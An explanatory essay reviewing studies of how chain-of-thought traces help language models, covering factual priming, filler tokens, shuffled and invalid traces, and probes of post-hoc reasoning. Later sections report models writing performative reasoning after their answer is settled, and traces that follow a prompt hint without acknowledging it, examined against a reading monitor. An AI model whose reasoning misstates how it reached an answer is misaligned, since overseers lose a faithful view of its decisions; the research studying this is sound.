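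The filler might also have helped by putting the model into its reasoning mode, in which developers may have trained it more heavily. To check this, the researchers tried a trace with a single "Let me think." The longer filler did consistently better, so length made a difference. In one example, the question was when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning, although its trace only restated the question and planned a search that it could not run. The long filler also led to 2018, while the short one led to a wrong answer. The example illustrates what the researchers mean by extra computation, but a model that gives two neighbouring years similar probabilities could switch between them by chance.

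On SimpleQA-Verified, performance rose as the filler grew to 2,048 tokens, then fell at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384. Adding more real reasoning can also stop helping. Zhao and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models and found that increasing it did not consistently improve factual accuracy for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues note that some reasoning can still be better than none.

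They also prove a limit on what reasoning can do for recall. Let *A* be the correct answer, *R* the model's response, *c* the question and *p* the trained model. If the model has no outside source of information, then

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; p | c)

where I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. In other words, the response can't contain more information about the answer than the model already had. The limit is compatible with the recall account, since a model that uses its stored information poorly can improve a great deal without reaching it. It does mean that reasoning cannot supply an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, that the model never learned.

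### Do the recalled facts help?

To isolate the content of the traces, Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini models to list the facts that the model had written in them. They also used Gemini models to remove anything already in the question and any statement that linked the question to the correct answer or to the answer the model had given. They then presented the remaining facts either in place of the trace, with reasoning on, or as extra context in the prompt, with reasoning off. For comparison, they presented filler of about the same length in each position.

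The facts did considerably better than the filler in both positions. They recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning. With reasoning turned on, the list of facts matched full reasoning on EntityQuestions while using far fewer tokens. This is the main evidence for factual priming. The two texts had roughly the same number of tokens, so extra computation alone does not explain the difference.

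For example, when asked to name the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model wrongly answered "Jitari Malla". With reasoning on, it listed ten kings and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then deleted the statement that Birendra was the tenth king and gave the model the other nine kings with reasoning off. It answered correctly. When they gave it filler instead, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, who was the seventh king.

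They call this a classic example of factual priming, but the list may also help the model count, as well as bring related names to mind. Once the model has the first nine kings in order, it only has to remember who succeeded Mahendra, the ninth, and texts about Nepal are likely to mention that far more often than Birendra's number in the line. The final step is still recall, because the list does not include the tenth king. But the list has turned a hard question into an easier one, much as naming Paris helps a model describe the climate of France's capital. Giving the model the nine names in random order, without numbers, would separate the two effects. The names should still help if they work by association, but most of the benefit should disappear if the model needs them for counting.

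The answer could still leak through despite the deletions. By default, the researchers kept facts that mentioned the answer without linking it to the question, so a list of facts about an author could contain the author's name. When they removed every fact that mentioned the answer, the list helped less but still did considerably better than filler, so seeing the answer can't explain all of the benefit.

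Even the stricter list could contain indirect clues. Suppose a model identifies a novelist early in its trace and then writes that the novel's publisher is based in Leeds. The second statement doesn't mention the novelist, but the model may have written it only because it already had the answer. The experiment would then show that the clue helps when someone supplies it, but not that it helped in the original trace. Taking only facts that come before the answer first appears in the trace would reduce this problem but not eliminate it, because a model can settle on an answer before writing it down.

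The comparison text is another weakness. With reasoning off, the filler was the sentence "There is no factual information in the context." repeated many times, and the model might respond to its meaning. Comparing related facts with filler also doesn't separate factual priming from a change in style. On the Bayesian account from the previous section, any list of accurate facts might lead a model to continue in the style of a reference book. A stronger control would be a list of true facts on an unrelated subject, such as the kings of Norway for a question about a record label. If unrelated facts helped as much as related ones, the benefit would come from the change in style and not from factual priming.

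*From Storage to Access* uses one model to write facts and another to answer. The researchers gave both models a question and an incomplete set of retrieved facts, and trained the first to add short statements that would help the second. The second model's weights stayed fixed, so any improvement had to come from the added text. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on three sets of mostly multi-step questions rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. A judge model classed more than 80% of the added statements as impossible to derive from the retrieved facts, which suggests that the first model had recalled them. However, the training rewarded any statement that led to a correct answer, including one that contained the answer. The second model may therefore have copied some of its answers, which makes this experiment weaker evidence for priming than the filtered lists are.

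### When the recalled facts are wrong

If recalled facts help a model find the right answer, false ones might lead it to a wrong one. Gekhman and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with web search to check the facts in all 100 reasoning traces for each question. They called a trace clean if every fact in it was correct and hallucinated if at least one was wrong, and they excluded traces that contained no facts or facts the checker could not confirm or refute. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of clean traces led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

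These pooled figures mix easy and hard questions. A model that knows little about an obscure record label is likely to get both the supporting facts and the answer wrong, even if neither error causes the other. The checker may add to the problem. It was instructed to mark a fact as incorrect if it found no evidence, so it could count a true but obscure fact as a hallucination, and obscure facts probably appear more often in traces about hard questions. The researchers reviewed 20 of its verdicts by hand and found all of them accurate, but that is a small sample from such a large audit.

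They then compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question, keeping only questions with at least ten of each. They plotted accuracy after hallucinated traces against accuracy after clean ones and fitted a line. If false facts made no difference and there were no sampling error, the slope would be 1. It was 0.84 for SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. The researchers conclude that hallucinated facts are associated with less accurate answers even after controlling for question difficulty.

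This result is much weaker than the pooled one, and sampling error may account for part of it. Ten traces give only a rough estimate of a question's accuracy, and errors in the variable on the horizontal axis flatten a fitted line. Suppose that false facts had no effect, that true accuracy averaged 50% across questions with a standard deviation of 32 points, and that every question had exactly ten clean traces. An ordinary fitted line would then have an expected slope of about 0.87, or about 0.95 with 30 clean traces per question. The average difference in accuracy within each question would be easier to interpret than the slope.

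Even a clear difference within questions would only be a correlation, because a model that starts with the wrong answer may invent facts to support it. Zhao and colleagues describe a trace in which gpt-oss-20b first suggested that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details and became "fairly sure" of the date, which was wrong. The false details may have made the model more confident, but they came after the wrong date.

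An experiment could settle the direction of causation by replacing one true fact in a trace with a false one, leaving the rest unchanged, and comparing the answers. The experimenter would also have to replace some true facts with other true ones, because any inserted sentence, even a true one, might change the answer.

The correlation is useful whatever its cause. Gekhman and colleagues estimated that keeping only traces that contained facts and no detected errors would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. Most of the improvement on SimpleQA-Verified, 2.3 of the 3.4 points, came from keeping only traces with facts of any kind. The full method uses a checker with web access, so not all of its gain comes from the model's own recall.

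### Training a model to reason for recall

Reasoning models learn to reason largely on mathematics and code, where a good trace may look different from one that helps recall. Melody Ma and John Hewitt tested this in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*. They first added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four models that already reasoned by default. Accuracy on two sets of factual questions rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, while three of the four models did slightly worse on mathematics. The gain is small, but it suggests that the models' default reasoning was not the best for recall.

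Ma and Hewitt then trained gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning on trivia questions, rewarding correct answers regardless of what the traces said. On new questions from the same set, the share of answers that matched exactly rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. Much of that gain came from better formatting. On a more lenient measure, which extracts the answer before checking it, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. The training also improved accuracy by 4.2 points on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant. Facts that were very hard to recall before the training mostly remained hard to recall afterwards.

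After training, the average trace grew from 94 tokens to 107, but Ma and Hewitt could not find a consistent improvement in the reasoning. In many cases where the trained model succeeded and the original failed, it simply stated the correct answer earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training taught the model to recall more helpful facts along the way. The new traces may still have aided recall in ways a reader can't see. But training also changed the weights, so the model may have become better at producing the answers with or without a good trace.

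Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, provide evidence for the second possibility. They used reinforcement learning to train models to answer single-fact questions without writing a chain of thought. Accuracy rose by about 27% in relative terms across three model families. The researchers had removed facts that overlapped between the training and test sets, so the models could not have learned the test answers during training. Training mostly took correct answers that had been unlikely and made them the most probable. The result supports the claim that models store facts they rarely express, but it also shows that models can learn to express them without a trace to prime them.

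*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) describes a way to tell, without further training, whether a model lacks a fact or has trouble retrieving it. The prompts told the model how to move through a hierarchy of knowledge but did not supply the knowledge itself. If the model then succeeds, the facts must already have been in its weights.

A similar approach could show what Ma and Hewitt's training changed. The original and trained models could each answer questions using the other's traces, cut off before the answer appears. If the trained model's traces help the original model, then training made the traces more useful for recall. If the trained model outperforms the original with either set of traces, the improvement is mainly in its weights.

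## Does the wording of a trace matter, or only that some text is there?

Experiments suggest that the wording of a trace matters, at least for some models and tasks. A real trace with its words in random order can help far more than an unrelated passage of the same length. But filler also helps some recent models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash answered each factual question once, repeating "Let me think." gave it most of the benefit of real reasoning. If filler worked as well as real reasoning for every model and task, the effect of a trace would count as a trick.

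### The history of filler tokens

The earliest tests of filler found no benefit. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning of commercial models with rows of periods, which did not improve their answers. In *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported the same result for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 with filler such as "a b c d e". Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman then showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that small transformers can learn to benefit from dots, but the models had to be trained on reasoning for the same task that could be split into parts and worked out in parallel.

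Filler suits parallel work because of how a transformer is built. Information moves up through the layers, so the network can use a dot's position to process what lower layers found at earlier positions. Nothing returns to the first layer unless the model writes it down as a token. Dots therefore let the model do more work in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest chain of steps. A written result such as "74" does lengthen it, because the result enters at the first layer and the next step can start from there.

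Some more recent models benefit from filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits the discovery to Ryan Greenblatt, who found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions with three linked steps from 18% to 34%. In the paper's own tests of open models, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on sums such as "the age at which Mozart died plus 93" from 54% to about 72%, and on systems of equations from 31% to 61%. Kimi K2 improved from 18% to 36% on the equations. Qwen 3 480B, also a large model, gained slightly on a spelling task and nothing on addition.

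Filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, which makes sense because a token can draw only on the text before it. Dots, numbers and letters of the alphabet worked about equally well, but numbers or letters in scrambled order did about 10 points worse on the Mozart-style sums. The choice of tokens therefore makes some difference even when the text is meaningless.

The dots also held information about the particular question. Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate values, such as the atomic number of tungsten, from the model's activations at those positions. They then copied the activations at the dots from one sum into another. The first sum's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. A filler trace can therefore carry a calculation that its text doesn't express, so we need to find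 out how much the words add in a real trace.

### Scrambling a finished trace

Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, tested this by keeping the words of a trace but disrupting their order. One model wrote a complete trace, and either the same model or another read it and answered the question. They used eight combinations of writer and reader from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, and asked 1,500 questions per condition on each of three multiple-choice tests. The table shows results for one combination on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and on MATH-Hard, a set of difficult problems without answer options.

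| What the second model read | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No trace | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Original trace | 84.2% | 72.3% |

On MMLU-Pro, the original trace added 34.3 points. Shuffling its sentences reduced the gain by only 0.7 points, so the order of the steps hardly mattered. Shuffling all the words still left a gain of 19.7 points, or 57% of the original gain.

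To find out how much local word order matters, Wang and Wei cut each trace into blocks of *n* words and shuffled the blocks, keeping the order within each one. They defined gap recovery as

GR(n) = (Acc(n) − Acc(words shuffled)) / (Acc(sentences shuffled) − Acc(words shuffled))

where Acc is accuracy. A score of 0 means that the blocks did no better than single words, and a score of 1 means that they did as well as whole sentences. For three-word blocks on MMLU-Pro,

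GR(3) = (78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6) = 8.7 / 13.9 ≈ 0.63

Two-word blocks scored 0.45, so the shortest block that recovered at least half the gap was three words long. Two or three words were enough in all eight combinations on MMLU-Pro, but mathematics sometimes required five.

Gap recovery doesn't count the benefit that shuffled words provide, and that benefit varies by task. On MATH-Hard, shuffled words kept 41% of the total gain in the combination shown and 30% in another. Word order seems to matter more when an answer depends on exact quantities and how they combine.

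Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, found much the same with three other models, each reading its own traces. They added "Thus, the answer is" after the trace so that the model had to answer at once and couldn't reason afresh. Without a trace, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46% of competition mathematics problems when it could reason first, but none when it had to answer immediately. The models solved 78–91% of these problems with intact traces and 62–90% with all the words shuffled. When the researchers instead replaced every word with a random one, chosen according to word frequency, the models solved at most 3%.

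Programming problems were a clear exception. Shuffling whole lines lowered accuracy by 2 to 10 points, and shuffling words reduced one model's accuracy from 56% to less than 1%. When a model drafts a program in its trace, the order of the draft probably matters because the answer must also be in order.

Some systems sample several answers and pick the one whose text the model assigns the highest probability or shows the most confidence in. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (2026) reports that these methods also chose about as accurately after the researchers disrupted the order of the reasoning. A model's confidence in a trace is therefore a poor test of whether its steps follow from one another.

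### Could the model be copying the answer?

A shuffled trace might help only because it contains the answer. Wang and Wei removed sentences that stated an answer, which made up 3–11% of the words in the traces. Accuracy did not change detectably on MMLU-Pro or on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and changed by about half a point on LogiQA, which tests logic. When they cut progressively more text from the end of each trace, accuracy declined gradually, without the sudden drop we would expect if the model relied on a concluding statement.

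Deleting words that the trace shared with the correct option, to test for subtler clues, lowered accuracy only slightly. Replacing those words with words from a wrong option lowered it more, but the model chose that wrong option only 6–8% of the time. Some clues remain despite these controls. For example, a trace that rejects all the other options reveals the answer without stating it.

Models copy much more when an experimenter replaces the whole answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested four sizes of Qwen3 on questions supplied with the relevant evidence. It replaced the correct answer in the trace with the title of an irrelevant paragraph. Between 40% and 64% of the answers that had been correct became wrong, and in 28–42% of cases the model gave the inserted title as its answer. Deleting a step from the trace changed only 5–16% of answers from correct to wrong.

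The two results probably differ because the experiments left different amounts of support for the right answer in the trace. Wang and Wei changed individual words in an argument for the correct option, while the other experiment removed the correct answer and put a complete alternative in its place. Results from Chen and colleagues fit this explanation. Inserting "Thus answer: 123." three times as often as the true answer appeared did not reduce the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, whereas hiding the true answer reduced it from 91.3% to 73.3%. So copying doesn't explain most of the benefit in Wang and Wei's experiments, but it can determine the answer in others.

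Wang and Wei also tried Wikipedia passages on the same topic as the trace and of about the same length. These produced almost no gain, which counts against extra processing time or general subject matter as the explanation for the gain from traces. They also shuffled the questions instead of the traces, and the models needed much longer blocks to make use of a shuffled question than a shuffled trace. Wang and Wei take this to mean that the models' tolerance of disorder is specific to reasoning traces. The difference may instead come from repetition, since a trace often repeats its key numbers and phrases while a question usually gives each fact once.

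### What a shuffled trace still contains

Wang and Wei call their explanation local co-occurrence activation. They propose that words and short phrases in the trace activate associations that make one answer more likely, without the reader following the argument from start to finish. On their account, a few neighbouring words are often enough to show what a word refers to. As evidence, they found that 64–70% of the relevant words in MMLU-Pro and MedQA traces were in stretches of three words or fewer. They counted a word as relevant if it also appeared in the question or the correct option, which is a crude measure.

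The shuffling results favour this view over the view that the model has to reconstruct a chain of reasoning. An argument with its words in random order has no steps to follow, yet it still helped considerably. This is close to priming, particularly when a model reads its own trace. If a stronger model wrote the trace, the words may also supply facts that the weaker model lacked.

But these experiments begin with a finished trace, so they can't show that writing it involved no computation. Suppose the model wrote this about the Highland walk: "Sixteen kilometres at four kilometres an hour takes four hours. Setting off at one, she finishes at five. The sun sets at half past four." The sentences are just as useful in reverse order, because the reader only has to compare the finishing time with sunset. The model still had to work out the finishing time when it wrote the trace, and shuffling the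 sentences preserves that result. Even a three-word block could contain "finishes at five". What looks like an association recalled from the model's weights may therefore be a result it finds in its context.

Chen and colleagues provide evidence for this in mathematics. Hiding every letter in GPT-OSS's traces raised its accuracy from 91.3% to 96.0%. Hiding every digit reduced it to zero, but this also hid the answers, which were whole numbers. Hiding only the correct answer is a fairer test, and the model still solved 73.3% of the problems. For example, one problem asked for the sum of certain number bases, which the model had identified in its trace as 21 and 49. With every "70" hidden, it could still find "21+49" and needed only one addition. For problems like this, the trace seems to help mainly by preserving work that is almost finished, as the computation account predicts.

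*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a method meant to stop other developers from training their models on a company's reasoning traces. The method moves each conclusion ahead of its supporting steps. People can still follow the text, but a model that learned to write in this order would have to state each conclusion before working it out. So a model's ability to read a trace with its steps out of order is no evidence that it could have written the trace in any order.

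### Why did recalled facts help when Wikipedia passages did not?

The Wikipedia passages didn't help, which seems to conflict with the evidence for factual priming. As the previous section described, Gekhman and colleagues recovered most of the benefit of reasoning by giving Gemini 2.5 Flash facts from its own traces. If related text helps a model recall an answer, a passage on the right topic should help too.

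Several differences between the two experiments could explain this. Gekhman and colleagues asked for obscure facts, while many of Wang and Wei's questions require the model to apply knowledge or draw an inference. The experiments also used different models. But the most important difference may be how the text was chosen. A search program picked the Wikipedia passages by matching keywords, whereas Gemini wrote its facts while trying to answer the question, so it could select facts close to the answer. If so, priming depends on specific associations, and a shared topic is not enough.

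Indirect clues to the answer could also explain the difference. Gemini may have already reached an answer when it selected its facts, so its selection could hint at that answer in a way that Wikipedia passages would not.

One experiment could separate these explanations by giving a single model three lists of equal length for each question. For the question about the tenth king of Nepal, one list would contain the facts the model recalled while answering it. Another would contain facts it recalled for a different question, such as when Nepal abolished its monarchy. A third would come from Wikipedia, rewritten in the model's style. If all three lists helped, a shared topic would be enough. If only the two lists from the model helped, the advantage would come from something about its own facts, such as how reliably it recalls them.

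If only the first list helped, the experimenter would still have to work out whether it helped through close associations or by giving clues about a choice the model had already made. People who don't know the answer could write a fourth list, using reference books to find facts closely connected to the question. If their list worked as well as the model's own, that would be strong evidence for factual priming, because the writers could not have hinted at an answer they didn't know. Running the comparison on both obscure facts and MMLU-Pro questions would show whether the original disagreement came from the difference in tasks.

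### Do invalid traces work as well as valid ones?

Whether a model's benefit from wrong reasoning suggests that the meaning of a trace is unimportant depends largely on how the model encounters that reasoning. It may read the reasoning as an example or write it on the way to its own answer.

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) replaced the reasoning in a prompt's worked examples with invalid reasoning. In one example, two sisters have 32 and 42 chocolates and eat 35. The altered solution subtracted 32 from 42, introduced an unexplained number and still gave the correct total, 39. With examples like this, an early OpenAI model answered 39.5% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 48.5% with valid examples and 15.4% with no reasoning in the examples. The paper describes the invalid examples as keeping over 80% of the performance,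 but that includes problems the model could solve without any reasoning in the examples. The invalid examples kept 73% of the gain that valid ones produced.

When the model answered correctly, its reasoning was almost always sound, so it was not imitating the faulty logic in the examples. The examples seem to have determined what kind of text it wrote, much as they would on the Bayesian account, while its ability to reason came from training. Relevance mattered far more than validity. When the reasoning in the examples had nothing to do with their questions, accuracy fell to 11.0%, lower than with no reasoning at all.

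Faulty examples can play a similar role in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) first trained a small model to imitate worked solutions containing errors. As the share of corrupted solutions rose to 100%, average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, partly because many of those solutions also ended in a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning on intact problems then raised accuracy to about 60%. When the model was first trained on just eight short, incorrect sums, it reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 35.0% when it went straight to reinforcement learning. The sums taught the model a format, and reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers. Like the results with faulty prompts, this doesn't show that a model can do without meaningful reasoning when it answers.

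*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) provides a stronger challenge, because its models wrote irrelevant traces and still gave correct answers. The researchers trained small transformers to find paths through mazes. One group learned only from solutions, a second also learned to write the steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, and a third learned from A* traces that had been swapped between mazes. On one type of maze, the models trained only on solutions solved 10.0%, those trained on correct traces 79.9%, and those trained on swapped traces 83.3%. On cave-like mazes unlike those in training, the models trained on swapped traces solved 95.4% and those trained on correct traces 62.1%. None of the traces written by the models trained on swapped traces was valid for its maze.

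Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that traces need to be consistent, but not correct. Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues interpret the result the same way in *Position* (2025), where they argue against describing such text as thinking. The models may instead have learned to use swapped traces as filler. A trace from another maze contains no information about the current one, but it gives the model many extra positions at which to compute in parallel. Training the same model on equally long rows of dots would test this.

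The most serious reply comes from Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), whose team includes two researchers from the maze study. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, they trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. On problems like those in training, models trained on swapped traces solved 82%, while models trained without traces solved 88%. On problems with 15 operations, the swapped models solved 20%, the models without traces 25% and the models with correct traces 99%. On problems with 20 operations, longer than any in training, the models with correct traces solved 83%, while the other two groups solved 17% and 18%, little better than always answering zero.

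Swapped traces were therefore useless for this task. A plausible reason is that each calculation depended on earlier results, so the extra positions could not replace a written chain of steps. A model may be able to do more of the work on a maze in parallel. If so, the maze result doesn't extend to problems that require many steps in sequence.

But traces did not have to be valid to be useful. Puduppully and colleagues also jumbled the opening sentences of the training traces into an unreadable block and left the rest intact. With 30% of the sentences jumbled, the models solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as models without traces, although none of their traces passed the check. The check rejects a trace for a single faulty step, so an invalid trace can still contain most of a sound calculation. With half the sentences jumbled, accuracy on 20-operation problems fell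 to 18%, the same as without a trace.

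## Is the answer settled before the trace, or worked out in it?

The recall, behaviour and computation accounts all depend on the answer still being open when the model starts writing the trace. If the answer is already fixed, the trace only justifies it. Researchers call this post-hoc reasoning.

Researchers commonly use two tests to see whether the answer is settled before the trace. They can train a probe on the model's activations just before the trace and see whether it predicts the model's eventual answer, or they can cut the trace short, perhaps before its first word, and make the model answer at once. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information that predicts the answer, while a forced answer shows whether the model can already use that information to reply.

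### Predicting the answer before the trace begins

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) probed five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. The models answered yes-or-no questions on four tasks. One task was to judge whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima.

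The probe was simple. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon. They averaged these over training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and subtracted:

w = mean(activations before yes) − mean(activations before no)

A new question scores highly if its activations point in the direction of w. The researchers measured success by AUC, the chance that a random question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a random one it will answer "no". Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

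| Task | Probe AUC, five models | Gemma 2 9B accuracy, no trace | Gemma 2 9B accuracy, with trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988–1.000 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Social acceptability | 0.993–0.998 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.808–0.961 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688–0.878 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The probe seems to predict the model's own answer, not just the correct one. Gemma 2 9B answered 87.8% of the anachronism questions correctly after a trace. If its errors were evenly divided between yes and no, a probe that tracked only the correct answer would have an AUC of about 0.88 at predicting the model's answers. The probe reached 0.999, so it must have predicted most of the mistakes too, unless many of them were replies the researchers couldn't parse.

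The probe did worst on logical deduction, where traces generally helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out those answers while writing. That is plausible for Gemma 2 9B, but the 2-billion-parameter Gemma gained nothing from its traces on the same task, and the probe's AUC was lowest of all there. The smaller model's answers may have been hard to predict because it was close to guessing.

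To test whether the direction w affects the answer, the researchers added multiples of it to the activations while the model wrote. This changed answers more often than adding random directions of the same size. In one case the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and used this to reach the wrong answer. In another, a model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

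Cox and colleagues argue that cases like the limes count against the idea that steering works by changing the reasoning, because the reasoning was still correct. But they steered every token after the prompt, including the final answer, so they may have pushed the model towards "no" only as it gave its answer. Stopping the steering just before the answer would separate the two explanations. Steering also had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS 20B, the only reasoning model they tried. This was true even on anachronisms, where the probe still predicted the model's answers well.

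### An early answer may be neither final nor used

A model can have an answer before it writes its trace, and the trace can still change that answer. Cox and colleagues took correct model responses and replaced the trace in each with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. They then tried traces with small errors that implied the opposite answer without stating it. On the anachronisms task, removing the trace changed 2–14% of answers, while a false trace changed 52–78%.

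Being able to predict an answer also doesn't show that the model has already chosen it. A teacher can predict that a good student will answer 391 when asked to multiply 17 by 23, but the student may still have to do the multiplication. Similarly, a probe might detect that a question involves something impossible, and that feature of the question may lead the model to write a certain trace and then give a certain answer. Cox and colleagues think their probes do pick up general concepts of this kind.

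A probe can even find information at a place in a model where that information doesn't affect the output. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a given city lies. The model never wrote the country's name, but from layer 12 onwards a probe (a simple classifier) could read it from the activations at the last token of the prompt with 92–100% accuracy. Merin then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt about a city in another country. The answer did not change, at least for replacements up to layer 20. The same replacement at the city's name, in layers 4 to 12, produced the other country's capital in 82–84% of prompts.

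### Easy questions and hard ones

Reasoning models write much longer traces, so there is more room for text written after the model has settled on an answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B on questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad multiple-choice exam, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

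Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace. The first was a probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far, since probes on single tokens did little better than chance. The second was to make the model answer partway through the trace. The third was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the unfinished text and reported which answer the text had reached, if any. When the probe is far more accurate than the monitor, the model's activations contain information about its answer that is not yet in the text. The researchers call this performative reasoning.

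On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks differed less for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

One MMLU-Redux question asked what "New World Order" meant. Before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything, the probe gave more than 90% to one option, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the model first favoured an answer that fitted Python 2. It changed its answer when its trace turned to Python 3, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

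Boppana and colleagues suggest that MMLU-Redux answers appear early because the questions mostly require recall. But the questions are also easier than those in GPQA-Diamond, and difficulty seems to have its own effect. When the researchers gave MMLU questions to smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe for the smallest model started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The questions required no less recall, but they were harder for that model. Reasoning could therefore still help a model recall facts. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash with obscure facts that the model usually got wrong when it answered directly, so the model can't have settled on the right answer in advance.

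Even on hard questions, a model writes some text after the answer is available. Stopping DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on GPQA-Diamond as soon as the probe's confidence reached 80% halved the tokens used and kept 97% of the original accuracy. On MMLU-Redux, a 95% threshold cut tokens by 68% and also kept 97% of the original accuracy.

Expressions of doubt were at least partly genuine. DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation in 4.5% of the steps in ordinary MMLU traces, but in only 2.0% of steps in traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. It was less clear whether reconsidering came before or after a shift in the probe's prediction. DeepSeek-R1 tended to reconsider after a shift on MMLU-Redux but not on GPQA-Diamond, while GPT-OSS tended to reconsider before one.

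How a model was trained also makes a difference. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, tested eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on commonsense and analytical questions for which reasoning usually helps little. After each step of a trace, they measured

cᵢ = P(final answer | question, first i steps)

A curve that stays flat as i increases suggests that the trace made little difference, while a rising curve suggests that the trace led the model to the answer. Models trained only to follow instructions changed their answer after the trace in 25% of cases, and models trained with reinforcement learning to reason did so in 24%. Distilled models, which had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's outputs, did so in 65%.

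The distilled models were also much less certain at the start. A model that first guesses at random among four options and then reasons its way to a definite answer will change its answer 75% of the time. So the 65% may reflect how badly these models answer without a trace, though in that case the trace still decides the answer. Their curves often rose sharply at the last step, which Lewis-Lim and colleagues take as a sign that the model needed the whole trace. But if the last step states the answer, we can't tell from the rise whether the earlier steps contributed.

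A trace can also influence an answer without accurately describing how the model reached it. When the researchers hinted at an answer in the prompt, some distilled models wrote traces that never acknowledged the hint but steadily raised the probability of the hinted answer.

### Giving a model its own trace in slices

If a model has already chosen its answer before writing the trace, seeing more of the trace should not make its answers more accurate. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues tested this with three Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026). They gave each model the first 10% of its trace, then 20%, and so on, and made it answer each time. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 31–42% with no trace to 49–73% with the full trace. On MMLU-Pro, which has over 12,000 questions, it rose from 40–50% to 61–79%.

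They compared this with three kinds of text of the same length:

| Text in place of the trace | Change in accuracy from no trace, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's own trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own trace with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

The ranges cover all five models and both sets of questions. The random-token results rule out length as the main cause. Reasoning about another question has the style of a normal trace but failed, so the models probably don't answer badly simply because their usual reasoning is missing. So for a substantial share of these questions, the final answer was not available at the start.

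Shuffling did more damage here than in the experiments by Wang and Wei. This may be partly because Ballon and colleagues shuffled tokens, many of which are only pieces of words. Shuffling tokens can break up a technical term that shuffling whole words would leave intact.

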